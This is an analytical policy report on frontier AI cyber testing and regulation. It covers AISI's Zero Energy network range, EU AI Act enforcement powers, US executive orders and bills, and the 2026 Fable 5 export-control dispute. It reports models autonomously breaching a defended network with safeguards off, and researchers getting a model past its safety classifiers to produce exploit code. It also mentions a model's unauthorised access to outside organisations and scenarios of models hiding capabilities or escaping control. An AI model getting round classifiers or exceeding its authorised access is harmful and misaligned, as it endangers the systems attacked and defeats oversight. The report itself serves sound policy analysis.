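Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had left a weak route for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy, to see whether models could discover a way through on their own, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team.

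| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title is the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

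Twelve successes are few, but they support a strong conclusion. If p is the chance of success in each run and the runs are independent, the lowest value of p compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

p^12 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.78

Under the same conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra should therefore succeed at least three times in four. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions.

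The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a well-defended network than that they can break into one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

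Other conditions may have made the task harder or hidden part of the models' ability. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer defences to get past but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute seems to have been most surprised that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before.

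### What officials knew before the release

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November and launched the model at about the same time. AISI therefore had its evidence before the release, but the public didn't learn of that evidence until about two weeks after the release.

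AISI could complete the testing in four days because the range already existed. Twelve runs of median length would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Four days would have been far too short to build a test for a new kind of danger.

Before releasing its first Astra model, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating itself, and AISI's independent demonstration supports that rating, particularly on the second condition.

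OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. A version that refuses less is available only to approved security users. It isn't clear how much AISI's test contributed to these decisions. The Zero Energy result also doesn't show whether the safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off.

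### The US executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models that lets companies decide whether to take part. He had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

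Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult and doesn't mention CAISI.

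Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, it could work with the government in four steps:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks whether it counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access from as early as 1 September.
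3. The government helps the developer choose which banks, hospitals or other trusted partners get the model on 1 October.
4. The developer releases the model on 1 November, whatever the tests have shown.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a developer could give officials two days and still comply. The period ends when "other trusted partners" get the model. PBS describes it as the period before public release, but the order's wording may give officials more time before the public launch than PBS's description implies. In the example, officials get access to the model two months before its public launch.

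The length was in dispute until shortly before the signing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days would be plenty for a test like Zero Energy, but tight if an agency found something unexpected and had to design a new experiment to understand it.

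The order goes further on defence than on stopping releases. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of server, the government can use the time before release to get those servers fixed. That would reduce the harm without requiring the developer to hold anything back, as long as the servers' owners install the fixes in time.

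This approach works less well for other dangers. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen wouldn't count as a covered frontier model. Hospitals also can't protect against a new disease by installing a software fix.

Keeping the benchmarks classified prevents developers from training their models to do well on the tests and criminals from learning which attacks worked. But it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the tests are hard enough or the threshold is sensible. The order provides for agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require them to publish any results.

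Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so agencies can't use it to make developers wait for approval. The wording doesn't stop Congress from requiring a licence later or affect what agencies can do under other laws.

Lawyers have still advised developers to take the scheme seriously. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order is formally voluntary but creates a substantial system, including the classified benchmarks and a government-run review period. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when planning a release, and says the framework could become a basis for stronger federal oversight. If developers follow this advice, the review may become normal practice without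 being legally required, but a company in a hurry could still skip it.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the details of the tests. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official didn't immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

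The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting about the tests on 4 August. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, but much less reason to hide the procedure. It could publish how long its reviews last, who sees the results and what happens when a model shows dangerous capabilities, without revealing any test questions. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that has "completed government testing" gave officials a month with the full model or an afternoon with a restricted one. The developer could then gain the kind of undeserved credibility that Ahern warns about in sandboxes.

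*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would exempt cheaper models with openly available weights. This would spare small developers a review they may not be able to afford, and most such models are probably less capable than the leading closed ones. But if the NSA's threshold works as the order describes, the exemption would matter only for an open model capable enough to exceed it, since models below the threshold wouldn't need one.

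Missing such a model would be especially bad because nobody can recall published weights. The AI Security Institute also argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, but this depends on somebody noticing when an open model is about to close that gap.

### American agencies before AISI

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

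Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company announced that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad. AISI had no legal right to demand access, and Stan reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model.

The American argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and each extra organisation with access is another place somebody could steal it from. But British systems run much of the same software, and a delay for AISI also delays the people who protect those systems.

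A second tester may also catch what the first one misses. If American agencies and AISI each independently detected 70% of dangerous models, together they would detect 91%. If the American review left AISI no time to test before release, only 70% would be detected. The real difference is probably smaller, because both would run similar tests and miss some of the same dangers. It could still be important for models on which the two disagree.

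AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its launch, so the request didn't end British testing before release. It is unclear whether American agencies had seen the model first.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. It explains that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

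*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

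In early December the White House set dates for the promises. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

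The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so an auditor may sign a contract before knowing what it will have to check. This needn't cause lasting problems if the auditors start slowly, but it makes the first audits hard to compare.

An audit of internal controls also checks something different from a test like Zero Energy. An auditor might confirm that a company ran every cybersecurity test it had planned, that its safety team saw the results and that the board discussed them, even if the tests were too weak to reveal what the model can do. To find out whether they were too weak, the auditor would need the skills and access to run its own tests. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid a conclusion that could lose it the contract.

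Auditors could examine models that a test tied to a release date would miss, such as the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. An auditor present throughout the year could ask how the company contains such models, provided the auditor's contract covers models that only the company's staff use.

### How this compares with a sandbox

Government testers and the accord's auditors reach companies that have little reason to enter an EU sandbox, but none of these arrangements gives outsiders the right to stop a release.

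| | EU AI sandbox | AISI testing | US testing framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Set by the sandbox plan; the authority may see only the company's results | The model itself, sometimes with safeguards off | The model, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Auditors that the company hires |
| Legal basis | AI Act; companies choose whether to join | Voluntary cooperation | Executive order; companies choose whether to take part | Voluntary commitments |
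| Publicity | Exit report public only if company and authority agree | AISI publishes many results, sometimes after release | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework | Commitments are public |
| Consequences | Authority can suspend the test or the company's participation | Developer decides what to change | Defenders can prepare; developer decides on release | Company decides, unless the government makes the accord binding |

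AISI is much better equipped than a typical sandbox authority to find a dangerous capability. It can spend five months building a single test, and it has examined models from several developers with the same methods, while a sandbox authority may assess a hiring tool one month and a triage system the next. But a sandbox authority can study how nurses or recruiters use a product, whereas Zero Energy included no real users.

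The sandbox also has clearer rules, set out in its plan, and offers some protection from fines. AISI offers frontier developers no such legal protection, but they get free expertise, can tell customers that a government has examined their model, and can end the cooperation at any time. Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill, it might hesitate to embarrass them, although its blunt reports on OpenAI's models suggest that it is still willing to do so.

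AISI is better at making its results public than either the EU's sandboxes or the American framework. Hospitals and banks can read what the Astra models did to Zero Energy and decide whether their own defences are good enough. Reading the results before the launch would have helped them more, but attackers could also have learned from early publication which model to try first.

The consequences differ less than the legal texts suggest. With a sandbox authority's powers under Article 57, AISI might have been able to end the test on 13 November, but that alone would not have stopped OpenAI from launching the model a few days later.

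## What powers regulators have to stop a release

If officials find a danger in an AI model before its release, most of the steps the law allows them to take leave the developer to decide whether to release it. Most of their binding powers apply after release.

### From advice to recall

Regulators can intervene in roughly seven ways, each stronger than the one before. The examples assume that tests have found the triage tool's problem with women's heart attacks.

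| Step | Example | Where the law provides it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The authority suggests retraining the tool on more women's records | EU sandboxes |
| Request | It asks the company to delay the launch, and the company may refuse | Needs no legal power |
| Condition | It lets the trial continue only if a nurse ranks every patient first | EU sandbox plans, Utah's agreements |
| Suspension of a test | It halts the trial, but the company may still sell the tool | EU sandboxes and tests on real people |
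| Refusal of approval | It denies a permission that the company needs before selling the tool | Some regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| Order to withdraw | It stops further sales, but hospitals that have the tool may keep using it | EU, under certain conditions |
| Recall | It makes the company take the tool back or disable it in those hospitals | EU, under certain conditions |

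A product that needs approval stays off the market until the authority grants it, whereas the other powers stop a release only if the authority acts. The EU, the UK and the US do not require approval for general-purpose models.

### National authorities and risky systems

Under *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate whether an AI system that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it. The authority then notifies the other member states and the European Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities in those states must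 restrict the system too.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but authorities can use them only if the company has broken the Act. The accuracy requirements for triage tools don't apply until December 2027, so until then an authority could show that the tool endangers women and still have no breach to act on.

Article 82 covers part of this gap. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority must require the company to remove the danger. It is uncertain whether an authority could use this power before the high-risk rules apply.

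The Act gives authorities a stronger basis for acting against uses it prohibits. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the July amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content from 2 December 2026. For prohibited uses, the period for objections is 30 days instead of three months. There is no sign that, by early December, any authority had used Article 79 to force a withdrawal.

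### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and help with biological weapons.

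The office's powers are in three articles. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows it to ask a developer for documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. A developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer can incur a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. That could give it much better access than a national sandbox authority that only reads the company's own test results.

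*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. "Request" is misleading because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine developers that don't comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* more accurately describes this as a power to require action. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that would be €900 million, which is enough to matter but perhaps less than a leading model earns.

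Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text requires less evidence for the harsher step. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal or recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

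It is also unclear how far Article 93 applies before a release. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office can ask questions early. But developers don't have to wait for an answer before launching, and withdrawal and recall imply that the model is already available.

So far the European Commission has mostly asked for information. It calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

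In October the Commission disclosed that the office had also sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

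Those cases may show whether the Act covers models still in testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about it. If the Act covers only models on the market, the AI Office might have no power over an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. There is no sign that the Commission has asked any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

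### Britain has a tester but no power to order

AISI can't issue binding orders. After the Zero Energy test, it could warn OpenAI, brief ministers and publish its results, but it had no statutory power to delay the release or set conditions on it.

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it had done so by December 2026. Regulators such as the MHRA can use their existing powers over products in their own fields, but a general-purpose chatbot may not belong to any regulator's field.

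### Export controls as a substitute

The US government had no law requiring approval before release, so it used export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Department of Commerce can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export.

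The Biden administration had already issued a rule under this law in January 2025, requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

Export controls let the US government act quickly. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence without first writing a rule for the whole industry, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts many of the department's decisions from the usual court review. Although these controls are aimed at foreign access, a developer that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones might have to withhold the model from everyone.

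U.S. export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but a dangerous model can also harm people at home. An American criminal could use a model to attack an American hospital without exporting anything. It is also debatable whether a foreign customer who types questions into a chatbot receives an export, since the weights stay on the developer's servers. The rules generally exempt software that anyone can download, so they are weakest for published weights.

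### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Two from July 2026 would let the federal government order a developer to stop. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
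| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A trigger such as 10 deaths, $100 million in economic damage, a model hiding its capabilities, or loss of control |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order the Secretary could issue. A provisional order would require a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Either order could cover development and internal use as well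 as release. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator with access to their unredacted records. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". That description is fair because most of the bill concerns reports and audits.

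The Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would set lower thresholds. It would let the government order a company to slow a model down as well as shut it off (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to do both. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

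Anthropic's draft bill would make a release harder to block. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, and the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of allowing the release.

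Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model, partly because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. He is probably right about the states. But the FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so both proposals would limit improvised action by other agencies.

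Involving a court is reasonable because a president could use the power to block models against companies he dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch", and he prefers its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment to those in the FRONTIER Act. A court could still guard against abuse if the law also required it to weigh the danger of doing nothing. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

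None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, said in September that a vote on a bipartisan AI bill might not come until the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

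### Approval before release

All three American proposals assume that a developer may release a model unless somebody stops it. Under approval regulation, the developer must first show that the model is safe enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares this approach to how the United States certifies aircraft, approves medicines and licenses nuclear reactors.

The main argument for requiring approval before release is that an order issued afterward may come too late, because nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. The requirement also gives developers a reason to cooperate with testers, because they can't launch until the evidence is good enough.

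Requiring approval before release also changes what happens when the evidence is weak. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The model can be released if the government has to prove it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove it is safe. Putting the burden on the developer is safer but can be unreasonable, since it may be impossible to prove that failures are very rare. An approval law would therefore have to say how much evidence is enough.

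Delay is the most practical objection. Mark and Scher warn that agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI. If approval took six months and a developer finished a better model every four months, each model would be out of date before anyone could use it. The public would also wait longer for benefits, including tools that fix the flaws attackers exploit. A review can be much faster when the tests already exist, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

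In the United States, opponents could also argue that requiring approval violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that make people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to share Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court agreed that his software was speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that machines run. The case never became binding precedent, so the question is still open.

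Mark and Scher, who work at two AI safety organisations, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people produce with it, but not its weights. They expect courts to allow approval regulation even if some protection applies, as long as the procedure is fair. That may be optimistic, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, and approval regulation would lose much of its advantage.

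An American agency couldn't introduce approval regulation by itself. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that approval regulation needs a new statute.

These objections are weaker against a narrow law than a broad one. Requiring approval for every AI product would delay thousands of harmless ones. Requiring it only for the most capable models, or only before a developer publishes their weights, would affect few companies and would cover the releases where a mistake is hardest to undo.

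### Whether sandbox evidence would meet the legal tests

Sandbox evidence fits Article 79 best. Once the accuracy requirements apply, a test showing that the triage tool ranks 30% of women with heart attacks too low would be strong evidence of a breach, and the authority wouldn't have to predict a catastrophe. The company might retrain the tool and argue that the result was out of date, and someone would then have to repeat the test.

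The same evidence is harder to use against a general-purpose model. A national sandbox test isn't an Article 92 evaluation, so the Commission couldn't rely on it alone to request measures against a systemic risk. The Commission might not see the exit report unless the company agreed to share it. The AI Office could instead ask the model's developer for its own test results, or a start-up could report the fault through a channel the office has opened for companies that build on other firms' models.

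The American proposals would need evidence of a kind that sandboxes rarely produce. A trial of a hiring tool or a triage tool will almost never show an imminent risk of 50 deaths in one incident. Even a result like Zero Energy proves only part of the case, because AISI had switched the safeguards off. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a model can break into hospital networks, put the chance that criminals will get past its safeguards at 60%, and think that such criminals would have a 30% chance of causing $1 billion in damage within months. The chance of the whole chain is:

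0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16, or 16%

That is an average loss of at least $160 million, which could easily justify a short delay. But a judge who had to find the risk imminent might well refuse to block the model. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would suit this situation better, since it requires only a preliminary finding and gives testers 45 days to look for more evidence. The Kill Switch Act could be even easier to use, because a test result showing that a model hid its capabilities might meet one of the Act's triggers without anyone having to predict the damage.

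Utah needs no such proof to end one of its pilots, because the company can't operate without the state's waiver.

### A request with an order behind it

Regulators rarely want to use their strongest powers, and often they don't need to. Suppose a regulator asks a developer to delay a launch, which would cost the developer €200 million. If the developer refuses and the regulator then orders a withdrawal, the developer loses the same €200 million plus €150 million in refunds and fines. If q is the developer's estimate of the chance of an order, refusing costs it on average:

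350q million euros

The developer saves money by agreeing to wait if q, the chance of an order, is above about 57%. If the regulator has no power to issue an order, q is zero, and only conscience or reputation gives the developer a reason to wait. A power that is hard to use is only slightly better. If the developer thinks a court would approve an order only 20% of the time, refusing costs it €70 million on average, less than waiting would, so it launches.

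The quality of the tests therefore matters even when nobody goes to court. Strong evidence raises q because the developer can see that an order would probably survive a challenge. The legal standard matters in the same way. A law that requires proof of imminent catastrophe weakens a regulator's informal requests about lesser dangers.

Before the Commission uses Article 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding, so the developer can't drop it later, even if a competitor launches a similar model.

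Officials can also pressure a developer using powers that have little to do with the model's danger, such as control over export licences or government contracts. This pressure may stop a release faster than any procedure in the bills. But if the developer gives in, no court examines whether the model was dangerous enough to justify blocking it.

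## What developers did when governments asked them to hold back

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign citizens. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within five hours. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. European regulators had already got Google and Meta to postpone AI products in 2023 and 2024. These cases, none of which came out of a regulatory sandbox, are the best available evidence on the fourth premise, that developers comply when a government wants a product held back.

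### The warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners so they could find and fix software flaws. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and described it at launch as "safe for general use". That claim relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests or answers that could help a hacker.

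The US government knew before the launch that Fable was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and AISI among the testers who had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its release. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told officials about the release date several times and they hadn't objected.

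Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The two sides also disagreed about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic ended its access after the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic.

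Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over this foreign access a couple of weeks before the order. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order. The weakness in Fable's safeguards may therefore have given officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted.

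Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to point out several software vulnerabilities that the safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

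### Two accounts of one Friday

The administration and Anthropic disagree about nearly everything that happened next. The administration's version comes from unnamed officials and from a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* summarises. Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and from unnamed sources close to the company. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes people on both sides.

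| | The administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Calls before the order | Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get the company to withdraw the model | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes |
| Information about the danger | A trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and officials told the company about it | The callers gave no details, and neither did the letter that followed |
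| Amodei's response | The chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Seriousness | The method opened up dangerous hacking abilities | It produced routine defensive work that other models could do |

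Outsiders can't check who said what on the phone, but they have more evidence about how serious the matter was. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. The researchers had asked the kind of questions people ask when defending their own systems. CyberScoop found other security experts who agreed that nobody had shown access to dangerous new capabilities.

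Part of the disagreement may come from how Anthropic had set its classifiers. To be surer of blocking every harmful request, the company also blocks many that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A user who gets past the classifiers may get answers only to requests in that margin. Officials and Anthropic could then both be right, because researchers would have got around the safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic seems to have had the better argument about the danger, although much of the evidence comes from its own tests.

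Anthropic may still have been wrong to leave the model up while it argued. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi denies that there was any jailbreak but thinks the company should have taken Fable down when the government asked. There is a good case for this, since on Friday afternoon neither side could be certain what else the method might unlock, and switching a model off for a weekend is easy to reverse. But a company that withdraws a product whenever an official asks, without hearing why, lets any official block its products.

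### A ban on foreigners that reached everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign citizen, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users, including Americans.

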